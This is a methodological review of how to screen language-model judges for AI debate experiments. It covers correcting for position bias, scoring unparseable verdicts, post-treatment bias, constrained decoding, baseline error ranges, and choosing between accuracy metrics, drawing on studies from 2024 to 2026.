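The correction reduces Claude Haiku 5.5's estimated side bias from 15 verdicts in 100 to 6. The model changed 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers swapped places, but it also changed 9 of 100 when it judged them again in the same order. This comparison is still needed at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as its provider allows. At that setting, Qwen3.8-27B changed 9 of 100 verdicts on repetition.

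The excess is a cautious measure. Suppose the exchange changes a verdict with probability c, and chance independently changes it with probability r. There are only two possible verdicts, so a verdict that changes twice ends up where it started. The share of verdicts that differ after an exchange is c(1 − r) + r(1 − c), and subtracting r leaves:

E = c(1 − 2r)

If order changes 20% of verdicts and chance independently changes 10%, then 26% will change after an exchange and 10% on repetition. The excess, 16 points, understates the true effect of order, which is 20 points. Lukassen and colleagues show that the excess can't overstate the effect even if order and chance aren't independent, provided that chance changes as many verdicts after an exchange as on a repetition.

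For screening, though, understating a bias is more dangerous than overstating it, because it lets a biased judge through. The understatement is worst when order and chance both affect the same close calls, which is likely. Qwen3.8-27B and Clef, a typed decision model built on it, each changed about 14 or 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers changed places. Clef never changed a verdict on repetition, so its excess over repetition is 14, while Qwen's is 6. Qwen may be less biased, or its inconsistency may be hiding some of its bias. Either way, Qwen is less consistent than its low excess suggests.

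The bias s needs this correction less because random changes go towards A about as often as towards B. They can shrink a real bias, but they don't create one. Three readings of each debate are enough for all these measures: the original, a repetition and the mirrored version.

### Judges from 2024 to 2026

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest side bias of their judges in every condition. After debates, GPT-4-Turbo's bias was about as small as that of their human judges. When they tried to use GPT-4-Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, to compare arguments, it always chose A. Such a judge has a = 1, b = 0 and s = 0.5, and would score 100% in an experiment with every correct answer in slot A.

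Khan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4-Turbo's confidence could reveal which verdicts depended on order. They expected it to be about 50% confident in any verdict that it reversed when the order was swapped. Its confidence was lower on average in those debates, but in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident and still reversed its verdict. Asking for a confidence score is therefore no substitute for mirroring, even if it works fairly well for a model like Jev. They had every debate judged in both orders and advised other experimenters to do the same.

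Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest that the bias has shrunk greatly since then, at least in ordinary language models. The table gives the number of changed verdicts per 100.

| Judge | After exchange | On repetition | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 5 | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 10) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 (2 to 9) |
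| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 (1 to 6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 (−1 to 3) |

The researchers call a judge biased only if the whole interval lies above 5. By this rule, the two models from 2024 are biased and none of the five from 2026 is. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 could still be biased, since their intervals extend to about 10.

The typed decision models are also from 2026, but all eight count as biased under the same rule, with an excess between 8 and 24. Every prompt had told the judges to ignore the order of the answers, so this instruction doesn't reliably prevent the bias. Lukassen and colleagues can't say why the bias returns in these models. Unlike the ordinary models, they give a verdict without first writing an explanation, which may be the cause.

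The direction of the bias varies too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both favoured the answer shown first, with s of about 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Five of the eight typed decision models leaned towards the answer shown second. Another, Perplexity Decider, had an excess of 8 but no overall preference for either position, because its flips in the two directions cancelled out. The excess shows that its verdicts depend on order, but a screening test based only on s would have missed this.

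A model's family doesn't reliably predict the strength or direction of its bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues asked six open models to grade texts by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every place, so an unbiased judge should choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, from the same family, was the least biased of the six on those summaries, even though Xu and colleagues conclude that the strength of the bias depends more on a judge's family than on its size.

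Their experiment matters for debates in which the judge gives a rating instead of just naming a winner. If the prompt lists the possible ratings, their order may influence the judge, and swapping the debaters won't reveal this bias. Reordering the list cancelled the bias in all six models, but it improved agreement with human raters mainly for the strongly biased ones. This fits the mixture model, in which a judge with a small L has little accuracy to regain.

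The most lopsided results come from the *BayesJudge* experiments. Zhang and colleagues asked three models which of two summaries of a news article was better, for 1,000 pairs of summaries. They gave each model every pair in both orders, at temperature zero, and required it to reply with only A, B, or C (for a tie). The table counts the pairs in which the order affected the reply.

| Judge | Affected pairs | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other changes | Approximate s |
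|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −0.40 |

"Other changes" include pairs in which the judge chose a summary in one order and called a tie in the other. These pairs count as neutral in the values of s.

This experiment didn't repeat any prompts unchanged, so some of the affected pairs may be random changes. Random changes can't explain the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, though, because they would have favoured the first slot about as often as the second, and the counts are 1 and 794. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is less clear. A split of 38 to 68 would be unlikely without any preference (p is about .005), but an s of −0.015 would change accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the model's bias is compatible with zero.

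The order decided most of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 had an excess of only 6 in the other study. The newer model may be better, but the tasks and instructions also differed. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a short explanation before its verdict, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer with one letter. Nobody has run both models with both prompts, so the cause is unknown. Debates also differ from pairs of short answers, and the small open models in the eight-judge experiment, also from 2026, still had a clear side bias.

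An experimenter therefore can't rely on a published figure for a judge's side bias, even for the same model. The test has to use the same prompt, reply format and kind of debate as the main experiment. If the main experiment will ask for only a letter to save money, the experimenter has to test the judge with letter-only replies, even if it has already passed a test in which it wrote explanations.

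## Unparseable verdicts and how they are scored

A verdict is unparseable when the code that reads the judge's reply can't find a choice in it, even if the judge followed the debate well. Even a small share of such replies, m, can distort an experiment, because m is often higher in one condition than in another and the experimenter has to decide how to score the missing verdicts.

### Why a verdict goes missing

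| Cause | Example | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | "I side with Alice", where the code expects "Answer: 1" | The parser, then the prompt |
| Truncation | The reply reaches its length limit before the verdict | The length limit, or the judge if it repeats itself |
| Context overflow | The transcript is longer than the judge's maximum input | The design of the experiment |
| Refusal | The judge won't discuss a sexual or violent topic | The judge |
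| Tie or abstention | "Both debaters are equally convincing" | The judge, unless the prompt allows ties |
| Provider failure | The company running the model returns an error | The host |

If the parser, the code that extracts the verdict, is too strict, a competent model can appear to fail. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes a benchmark in which models measure tumours and other features in medical images. The original parser accepted an answer only between two particular tags. When a second language model reread the replies and looked for the answer anywhere in the text, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's replies with a readable answer on the tumour task rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. Nearly all of its apparent failures were formatting errors. The models were taking a test rather than judging debates, but a verdict parser can fail in the same way.

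A parser can also return the wrong verdict, which is worse because nothing seems to be missing. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of models that give in when a user objects, the first run produced 190 verdicts of "correct" and none of "incorrect", implying that a very small model had answered every trivia question correctly. The error arose because a search for "correct" also matches "incorrect". The researchers fixed it by matching whole words and testing for "incorrect" first. They recommend checking for impossible totals before trusting any verdicts.

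Using another model as the parser handles unusual wording, but that model may supply its own verdict. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) had three models read other models' analyses of whether a piece of code was vulnerable. About 5,200 analyses had no verdict line. Each reader found an answer in more than 99% of these, but the share read as "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57% across the three readers. Some of those answers may have been guesses. MedVision reduces this risk by hiding the right answers from the second model and making it quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then checks that the quotation appears in the reply.

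Truncation can come from the judge, the settings or both. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had two models compare pairs of chatbot answers. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Gemini had sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments models write in). Ayyagari attributes this to the experiment's settings, which kept the model's hidden reasoning to the minimum. Screening Gemini out for these failures would have rejected it for a fault that a different setting would probably remove.

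Refusals depend on the subject of the question. Lukassen and colleagues got no verdict on 0 to 2% of their requests to each ordinary language model. Most of the missing verdicts involved sexual role-play, which Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to judge and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered with an empty reply. A judge that fails in this way might never do so in debates about invented countries.

A provider failure isn't evidence about the judge, so experimenters should record it separately and send the request again. They should also keep every raw reply so that, if the parser is at fault, they can correct the verdicts without paying for new ones.

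### Scoring rules and what they assume

Suppose an experimenter adds a treatment, such as access to an oracle. The judge is wrong in 10% of its valid verdicts with or without the treatment, but m, the share of verdicts that are missing, rises from 1% to 4% with it. Whether the treatment seems to do harm depends on how the experimenter counts the missing verdicts.

Let e be the error rate among valid verdicts and u the error rate that the experimenter assigns to the missing ones:

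measured error = (1 − m)e + mu

| Scoring rule | u | Error without treatment | Error with treatment | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 10.9% | 13.6% | +2.7 |
| Half credit | 0.5 | 10.4% | 11.6% | +1.2 |
| Valid-only | e | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

Strict scoring counts every unparseable verdict as an error. This is the right rule for measuring how often the whole procedure, including the parser, delivers a correct verdict, but it is a misleading measure of how well the judge weighs arguments because it assumes that every missing verdict would have been wrong. In this example, the 2.7-point rise comes entirely from parsing.

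Valid-only scoring excludes missing verdicts, which amounts to assuming that the judge would have been wrong on them as often as on the others. This is plausible if a server fails at random, but less so if the judge runs out of space on the hardest debates.

Giving half credit for a missing verdict treats it as a coin toss. This suits real ties, and both Ayyagari and the leaderboards in that study score ties this way. It suits truncated replies less well, because a judge that is usually right would probably have given the right answer if its reply had not been cut off.

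A retry replaces the missing verdict with a new one. If the judge is wrong in 30% of the replacements, the error rates in the example become 10.2% and 10.8%, a difference of 0.6 points. Retrying keeps difficult questions in the experiment, but it assumes that the verdicts a judge gives resemble those it would have given where it failed to answer. This assumption would fail for a judge that gives a verdict only when its confidence is high. The retry limit also needs to be the same in every condition. At temperature zero, a retry may just reproduce the failure.

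An experimenter who doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions can calculate a worst-case range. The lowest possible difference comes from counting every missing verdict as wrong without the treatment and right with it:

9.6% − 10.9% = −1.3 points

The highest comes from doing the opposite:

13.6% − 9.9% = +3.7 points

The treatment could therefore have reduced errors slightly or increased them by almost 4 points. This range is 5 points wide, the sum of the two rates of missing verdicts, 1% and 4%. Equal rates would not in themselves make it narrower, since 4% in both conditions would give a range of 8 points. Running more debates would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, which comes on top of this range, but it would not narrow the range itself, because verdicts would still be missing at the same rate.

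Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had to report such a range. They asked judges whether an AI agent had broken a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. As in the test for order effects, they measured how much more often verdicts changed after the rewording than when the same prompt was repeated. For Gemini 3 Flash, 153 of 735 comparisons had no readable verdict after the rewording, despite up to two retries. Scoring only the readable verdicts gives an excess of 7.6%, and counting all 153 as changed gives 26.6%. The minimum is about 5.8% rather than 7.6%, because it assumes that none of the 153 verdicts changed.

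Gemini was the least stable of the four main judges by any of these figures. In a later repetition, its range was 3.2% to 17.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.0%, so which of the two looked less stable depended on the scoring rule.

### Measured rates

Most small models almost always give a readable verdict when the judging task is simple. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Each model saw a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. It gave 64,824 verdicts with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and another 64,824 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, enough for step-by-step reasoning.

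With a limit of 10 tokens, 11 of the 13 judges tested gave a readable verdict at least 99.9% of the time, and the lowest rate was 94.0%. The researchers didn't test three other judges at this limit because those models always reason first and would have used up all 10 tokens before reaching a verdict. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, 13 of the 16 judges gave a readable verdict more than 99% of the time, and the lowest rate was 95.3%.

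Even these low failure rates can change a result. Laddha and colleagues used strict scoring, so dividing their accuracies by the share of readable verdicts approximates their valid-only scores. The table shows how much accuracy rose or fell when the judge had room to reason.

| Judge | m, 10 tokens | m, 8,192 tokens | Change, strict (points) | Change, valid-only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.98% | 2.59% | +22.4 | +21.4 |
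| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.94% | 4.69% | +8.5 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00% | 0.79% | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02% | 0.21% | −3.1 | −2.9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.02% | 0.00% | −2.4 | −2.4 |

Strict scoring understates the benefit of reasoning for Qwen3-0.6B by more than 2 points, because that model more often failed to give a verdict when it reasoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, it overstates the benefit by a point. A reader couldn't tell the direction of the error from each judge's rate of unparseable verdicts (m) in a single setting. A judge with a low m can also be inaccurate. With the short limit, Llama-3.2-1B gave a readable verdict 94% of the time but was right only 43% of the time.

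Failures can be more common on other tasks. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 94.2% of 52,500 judgments were readable, but the smallest of the seven models failed in 23% of its judgments. The researchers calculated each model's error rate three ways, counting the missing judgments as positive, counting them as negative, and leaving them out. The choice changed the error rate by less than 2 points for five models and by at most 6.1 points for the other two.

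The acceptable m therefore depends on the size of the effect the experimenter is looking for. With 3% of verdicts missing in each of two conditions, the worst-case range is 6 points wide. That hardly matters for a benefit of 28 points, which Khan and colleagues found when only the debaters could read the text. But missing verdicts at that rate could hide or reverse most of the effects in the eight-judge experiment, where no commercial model changed by more than about 6 points.

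Experimenters should report the scoring rule, and m for every judge in every condition. An overall m of 2.5% could mean 2.5% in both conditions, or 1% in one and 4% in the other. Weng and colleagues propose a reporting template, the Judge Card, with fields for the number of unparseable replies, the parsing and retry rule, and the results under both ways of scoring.

Existing cut-offs differ widely. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) kept models that produced the requested format in at least 90% of replies, while Ayyagari stopped a run if more than 1% of its verdicts were unreadable. If two conditions each just met the 90% standard, the worst-case range for the difference between them would be 20 points. Confirming a low failure rate also takes many replies, since zero failures in 50 is still compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

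### Why dropping verdicts can bias a comparison

Valid-only scoring uses only the verdicts that can be read. If the treatment affects which replies are readable, leaving out the others means comparing different sets of debates. Social scientists call this post-treatment bias.

Researchers may drop participants who fail a manipulation check, a question that tests whether they took in what the experimenter showed them, hoping to study only those who paid attention. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that this has the same effect as different people dropping out of each group. Random assignment made the groups comparable, but they may no longer be comparable after people are dropped.

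*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) illustrates this with a course meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers look only at students who have little interest in politics after the course. Those who took it and still have little interest are probably the hardest to engage. Students who didn't take it may have little interest because nobody encouraged them. The first group might therefore vote less even if the course raised turnout. The bias can be of any size and in either direction. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment could have affected. About one in four dropped cases this way.

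An unanswered email is an even closer parallel to a missing verdict. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from people with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could do this only for answered emails, and the sender's name affected which emails were answered.

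Equal rates of unparseable verdicts don't remove the bias. Suppose a debate experiment has 800 easy questions, on which the judge is wrong 5% of the time, and 200 hard ones, on which it is wrong 40% of the time. Debate changes neither rate, so the true error is 12% in both conditions. In each condition, 50 replies have no verdict. In the no-debate baseline, all 50 are on easy questions, perhaps because the judge refuses to answer without evidence. After debate, all 50 are on hard questions, because the judge reasons for too long and reaches its output limit.

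| | No-debate baseline | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid verdicts on easy questions | 750 | 800 |
| Valid verdicts on hard questions | 200 | 150 |
| Valid-only error | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| Error on the 900 questions with a verdict in both conditions | 10.8% | 10.8% |

Valid-only scoring shows a benefit of almost 2 points that doesn't exist. Strict scoring also shows a false benefit, with error rates of about 16.8% and 15.0%. An experimenter who saw m at 5% in both conditions might have concluded that the missing verdicts cancelled out.

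*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) relies on a similar argument. Its seven judges failed to give a valid score in fewer than 3% of replies, and the mix of causes, such as answering with words instead of a number, was almost the same for original and altered prompts. The researchers conclude that leaving out the failures doesn't systematically bias their comparisons. The similar mix of causes makes a large bias less likely but, as Aronow and colleagues prove, can't rule one out, because different items may fail in each condition. The low failure rate is more reassuring because it limits how much the missing scores can affect the results.

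Leaving out ties, as Lukassen and colleagues did for the typed decision models, can cause the same problem. A misleading cue in a prompt can push a model from a clear preference to an exact tie, and excluding that answer hides the cue's effect. The researchers note that excluding ties slightly understates the bias of the two models with the most ties.

In a debate experiment, the judge can see the same question in every condition, so the experimenter can keep only the questions with a valid verdict in all of them. In the example, this removes the false benefit, as the last row of the table shows. The same filtering is usually impossible in experiments on people, because each person receives only one treatment and nobody can tell whether someone who passed a check would also have passed it in the other group.

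*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses this method. The researchers retried temporary provider failures and excluded questions that kept failing, which made up less than 5% of any dataset. They then compared debate with consultancy only on questions that were valid in every format. In one comparison on the code problems, this left 973 of 976 for Qwen3.5-35B and 952 for the smaller Qwen3-4B. They also withheld all results from another small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, because its replies too often became repetitive.

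The remaining exclusions can't reverse the larger gains. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 7.6 points on the questions kept, as it did for Qwen3.5-35B, and the experimenter excludes a full 5% of the questions. Even if debate turned a right verdict into a wrong one on every excluded question, the overall gain would still be about 2.2 points. A gain of 1.3 points, which gpt-oss-20B showed on the same problems, could become a loss.

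Matching the questions doesn't remove every bias, because a judge may give a parseable verdict on a question in one run and not in the next. If it tends to give unparseable verdicts when its reasoning is going wrong, the remaining verdicts will overstate its accuracy. The result also applies only to questions on which the judge can give a parseable verdict in every condition, so it will miss debate's largest benefits or harms if they occur on questions that overwhelm the judge.

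Exclusions are safer when they depend on something the treatment can't affect. Aronow and colleagues show that dropping people who fail a pre-treatment check causes no bias, although the result then describes only those who passed. An experimenter can likewise remove a question with a corrupted file, or reject a judge that often gives no verdict in separate practice debates.

### Forcing the judge to use a readable format

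Many hosts can prevent format errors with constrained decoding. Before each token, the software rules out every continuation that would break the required format, such as JSON, a standard layout for data with named fields. This nearly eliminated unreadable verdicts from Ayyagari's Gemini judge. The required format put the explanation before the verdict, so the model could still reason before choosing.

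Enforcing JSON output can lower accuracy, though, and the loss varies widely between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it. Asking changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. An experimenter who enforced JSON for all three could mistake Llama's drop in accuracy for poor judgment.

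*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested how well models write structured data. Enforcing the output format raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered that of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%, so even very large models can lose accuracy.

Other tests found little harm. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcing the format changed the accuracy of the extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for three commercial models. It didn't always improve the format, and the share of GPT-5.4's replies that passed the JSON check fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

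The order of reasoning and formatting may explain some of the disagreement. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models first reasoned freely about a word puzzle and then put the answer into a fixed format. Enforcing JSON at the second step raised their accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. For five of the six, the gain was smaller than the reported margin of uncertainty, so the safest conclusion is that enforcement did no harm.

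Requiring a verdict without any reasoning is riskier. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B was right 94.6% of the time on one set of commonsense questions when it could reason, but only 71.4% when it was limited to 10 tokens. On mathematics, where the judge could often compare the final answer with the reference, most judges did as well or better with the short limit. A debate judge has no reference answer, so the commonsense result is probably more relevant to debate.

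These results favour letting a debate judge reason freely and enforcing the format only for the final choice. The experimenter should still compare accuracy with and without enforcement on practice debates, then use the same setting in every condition. If the experimenter enforces the format only for the long debate transcripts, because only they produce unreadable replies, any accuracy lost to enforcement will appear to be caused by debate.

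## Error without an oracle: how good a judge should be at the start

A judge can treat both slots alike and always give a readable verdict but choose the wrong answer too often to be useful. Experimenters therefore also measure no-oracle error, the share of wrong verdicts when the judge can't check anything in the speeches. The ideal error is above zero because the judge stands in for a supervisor who will inevitably make some mistakes.

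### Knowledge, skill and the ceiling

No-oracle error depends on what the judge already knew, how well it weighs arguments, and how much the debaters told it. Two baselines help to separate these factors. The no-debate baseline measures how well the judge does with only the question and the two answers, and the full-text baseline how well it does when it can read the source text.

Khan and colleagues have figures for all three levels, from questions about science-fiction stories. The table shows accuracy.

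| What the judge sees | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| The same, plus a debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Probably above 89% |

(They didn't test people with the whole story, so the last figure comes from an earlier study of similar questions. The debates also included labels on verified quotations, which makes the middle row slightly easier than a true no-oracle test.)

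The top row measures prior knowledge. The model scored 48%, so it was guessing. It hadn't memorised the stories, and the wording of the answers didn't give away which was correct. The bottom row is a ceiling, since we can't expect a judge to learn more from a debate about a story than from the story itself. The two rows are 44.5 points apart, and debate gained 28 of those points, or 63%.

Not all of the missing 16.5 points are the judge's fault. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Inattentive judging contributed to only 25% of these errors. A high error rate without an oracle can therefore mean that the debaters are weak, so candidate judges should all read the same debates.

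No-oracle error alone can't separate a judge's knowledge from its skill. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 15% of debates, but in the no-debate baseline one is wrong 50% of the time and the other 14%. The first has learned a great deal from the speeches, while the second has learned nothing and may have ignored them. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports no-oracle errors of 1.9% and 18.6% for its two judges but neither of the other baselines, so readers can't tell how much the wording of the answers helped.

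When a task has no hidden text, as in a mathematics problem, the no-debate and full-text baselines are the same condition because the judge already has all the information it needs. The baseline then measures whether the judge can work out the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, on their own, Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles and Qwen3.5-35B solved 65.2% of the code problems, so the two judges started their debates with very different levels of ability at their tasks.

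Carro and colleagues measured the no-debate baseline just before each debate, so they could see which verdicts the debate changed. However, a judge may be less likely to change an answer it has just given. Measuring the baseline in a separate run avoids this problem.

The ceiling may also be lower than it looks because the answer key contains mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge* abandoned three sets of problems because too many were mislabelled. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to have a 5% error rate.

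### Why there should be a lower limit as well as an upper one

No-oracle error should have a minimum as well as a maximum, because a judge with almost no errors can't show a significant improvement. A judge with a 2% error rate will make about 5 errors in 250 debates. Even if an oracle corrects all five and causes no new ones, the p-value is about .06, so the effect isn't significant.

At the other extreme, a judge with an error rate near 50% may be guessing. If it is, a misleading oracle can't make its guesses worse, and a helpful one may not make them better, because a judge that can't follow the speeches may not follow the oracle's replies either. Kenton and colleagues gave little weight to Gemma 7B, their weakest judge, for this reason.

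A judge can have an error rate near 50% without guessing. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about each topic, its accuracy before the debates was 52%, an average of 91% when the belief was true and 13% when it was false. After the debates, the figures were 93% and 8%, so the average had hardly moved. Experimenters should check for a split like this before rejecting a judge whose error rate is near 50%.

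Judges can also run out of room to improve well before they reach perfect accuracy. In the code experiment described earlier, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.837 after debate, hardly more than the smaller judge's 0.833, and it already scored 0.805 after consultancy. Wherever debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges that saw the critic's argument scored within 0.03 of the critic. The critic's ability therefore seems to have limited the judges to about 0.84, and the larger judge was already close to that without a critic.

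The experimenter needs a judge whose no-oracle error falls in a range that leaves room for it to rise or fall. The no-debate baseline also needs its own requirement, because a judge can fall in the middle of that range and still reach nearly all its correct verdicts from prior knowledge. An experiment with such a judge can test whether debate misleads it about what it already knows, but hardly tests whether it can learn from debate.

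### How the scale can reverse a comparison

Suppose access to an oracle raises one judge's error from 2% to 5% and another's from 20% to 25%. The second judge's error rises by more percentage points, but the first judge's more than doubles.

| | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Error without the oracle | 2% | 20% |
| Error with the oracle | 5% | 25% |
| Rise in points | 3 | 5 |
| Ratio of the error rates | 2.5 | 1.25 |
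| Odds ratio | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The odds of an error are the number of wrong verdicts for each right one, and the odds ratio compares them with and without the oracle. If the error rate rises from e₀ to e₁:

odds ratio = [e₁ / (1 − e₁)] / [e₀ / (1 − e₀)]

An experimenter who measures harm in percentage points will conclude that the oracle harms weak judges more than strong ones, but the same verdicts will lead to the opposite conclusion if the experimenter uses odds ratios, as many standard statistical models do.

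The results of Carro and colleagues show this reversal. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points from debate, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 3.0. But debate multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 1.68 for GPT-5.2 and by 1.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, which had started with fewer errors. The data are too noisy to show a real difference between these judges on either scale, but someone ranking them would still have to choose between points and odds.

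More data wouldn't settle the matter, because two judges that start with different error rates usually can't show equal effects in both odds ratios and percentage points. If an oracle doubled each judge's odds of an error, the stronger judge's error rate would rise from 2% to 3.9% and the weaker judge's from 20% to 33.3%, which is a difference of more than 11 percentage points between the two increases.

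A difference in percentage points counts the extra wrong verdicts, so it suits someone who wants to know how much damage an oracle would do in practice. An odds ratio suits a theory in which each piece of evidence shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, wherever they started, but it is very uncertain when errors are rare. With 300 independent debates in each condition, the stronger judge's odds ratio of 2.6 has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 6.7.

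Experimenters should choose the scale in advance and publish the error rates themselves, so that readers can calculate the result on the other scale. A claim that one judge's performance drops more than another's is much safer if it holds on both scales. The two scales rarely disagree about which judge's performance drops more when the judges have similar error rates without an oracle, which is another reason to admit only judges whose no-oracle error rates fall within a fairly narrow range.

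### When one verdict is right more often than the other

In the experiments with proposers and critics, the proposers were right 55% to 78% of the time, so a judge could look accurate by approving every proposal.

Two numbers describe the performance of a judge that approves or rejects solutions. Sensitivity is the share of right solutions that it approves, and specificity is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Three common summaries combine information about both kinds of solution:

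balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

macro-F1 = (F1 for "right" + F1 for "wrong") / 2

The F1 score for a verdict is 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is how often that verdict is correct and R (recall) is how often the judge gives it to solutions that deserve it. Youden's J is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. It is 0 for any judge that ignores the solutions, however often it approves, and 1 for a perfect judge.

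The published results for Qwen3.5-35B on the code problems give enough detail to calculate all of these. Proposers were right on 73.7% of the problems.

| | Approves everything | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 0% | 38% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 80% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
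| Macro-F1 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Debate's entire benefit came from helping the judge reject wrong solutions. Specificity rose by about 28 points, but only 26.3% of the solutions were wrong, so accuracy rose by only 7.6 points. After consultancy, the judge was 7 points more accurate than one that approved everything. A judge that approved every solution without reading it would have had an error rate of 26.3%, so it would have passed a screening test that accepted any error rate below 30%.

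In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 as an example of a judge with 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They wrote that it always agreed with the consultant on the logic puzzles, but their results table gives it a macro-F1 of 0.615, so it must have rejected some solutions.

Julian Michael, the first author of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, objected in a comment that macro-F1 might favour debate. Suppose half of the solutions are right and the judge guesses in both conditions, but approves 50% of solutions after debate and 90% after consultancy. Its accuracy is 50% both times, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 after debate and about 0.40 after consultancy. Michael gave the second figure as 0.18, which overstates the gap, but his point stands. Consultancy does make judges more likely to approve, so part of debate's apparent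 benefit could have come from the measure. He added that earlier experiments avoided the problem by making each answer right half the time and using accuracy.

The researchers agreed that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge approves. They said they couldn't use accuracy instead because their proposers choose their own solutions and are usually right, so accuracy would favour consultancy, which tends to produce approvals. They then calculated how much of debate's gain in macro-F1 could come from the change in approval rate. On the code problems, the judge approved 86.4% of solutions after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Judges approving at random at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, so the change could explain only about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain.

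They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which gives every guessing judge the same score. Debate's advantage remained significant for all five pairings that had shown a gain in macro-F1, with gains of 5.8 to 14.3 points in balanced accuracy. This answers Michael's statistical objection. His other criticism, that a debate isn't adversarial if the critic is free to agree with the proposer, is about the design, so changing the measure can't resolve it.

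*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy. One of its examples compares two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 replies, 83 of which are violations. Sensitivity is the share of violations a judge finds.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
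| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge B scores higher on both accuracy and macro-F1, because violations are rare and Judge B raises fewer false alarms. If half of the replies were violations and both judges kept the same error rates on violations and non-violations, Judge A would have the higher macro-F1, at about 0.81 to 0.74. Balanced accuracy would stay the same. A measure that changes with the mix of questions is a poor basis for screening, since the main experiment may have a different mix.

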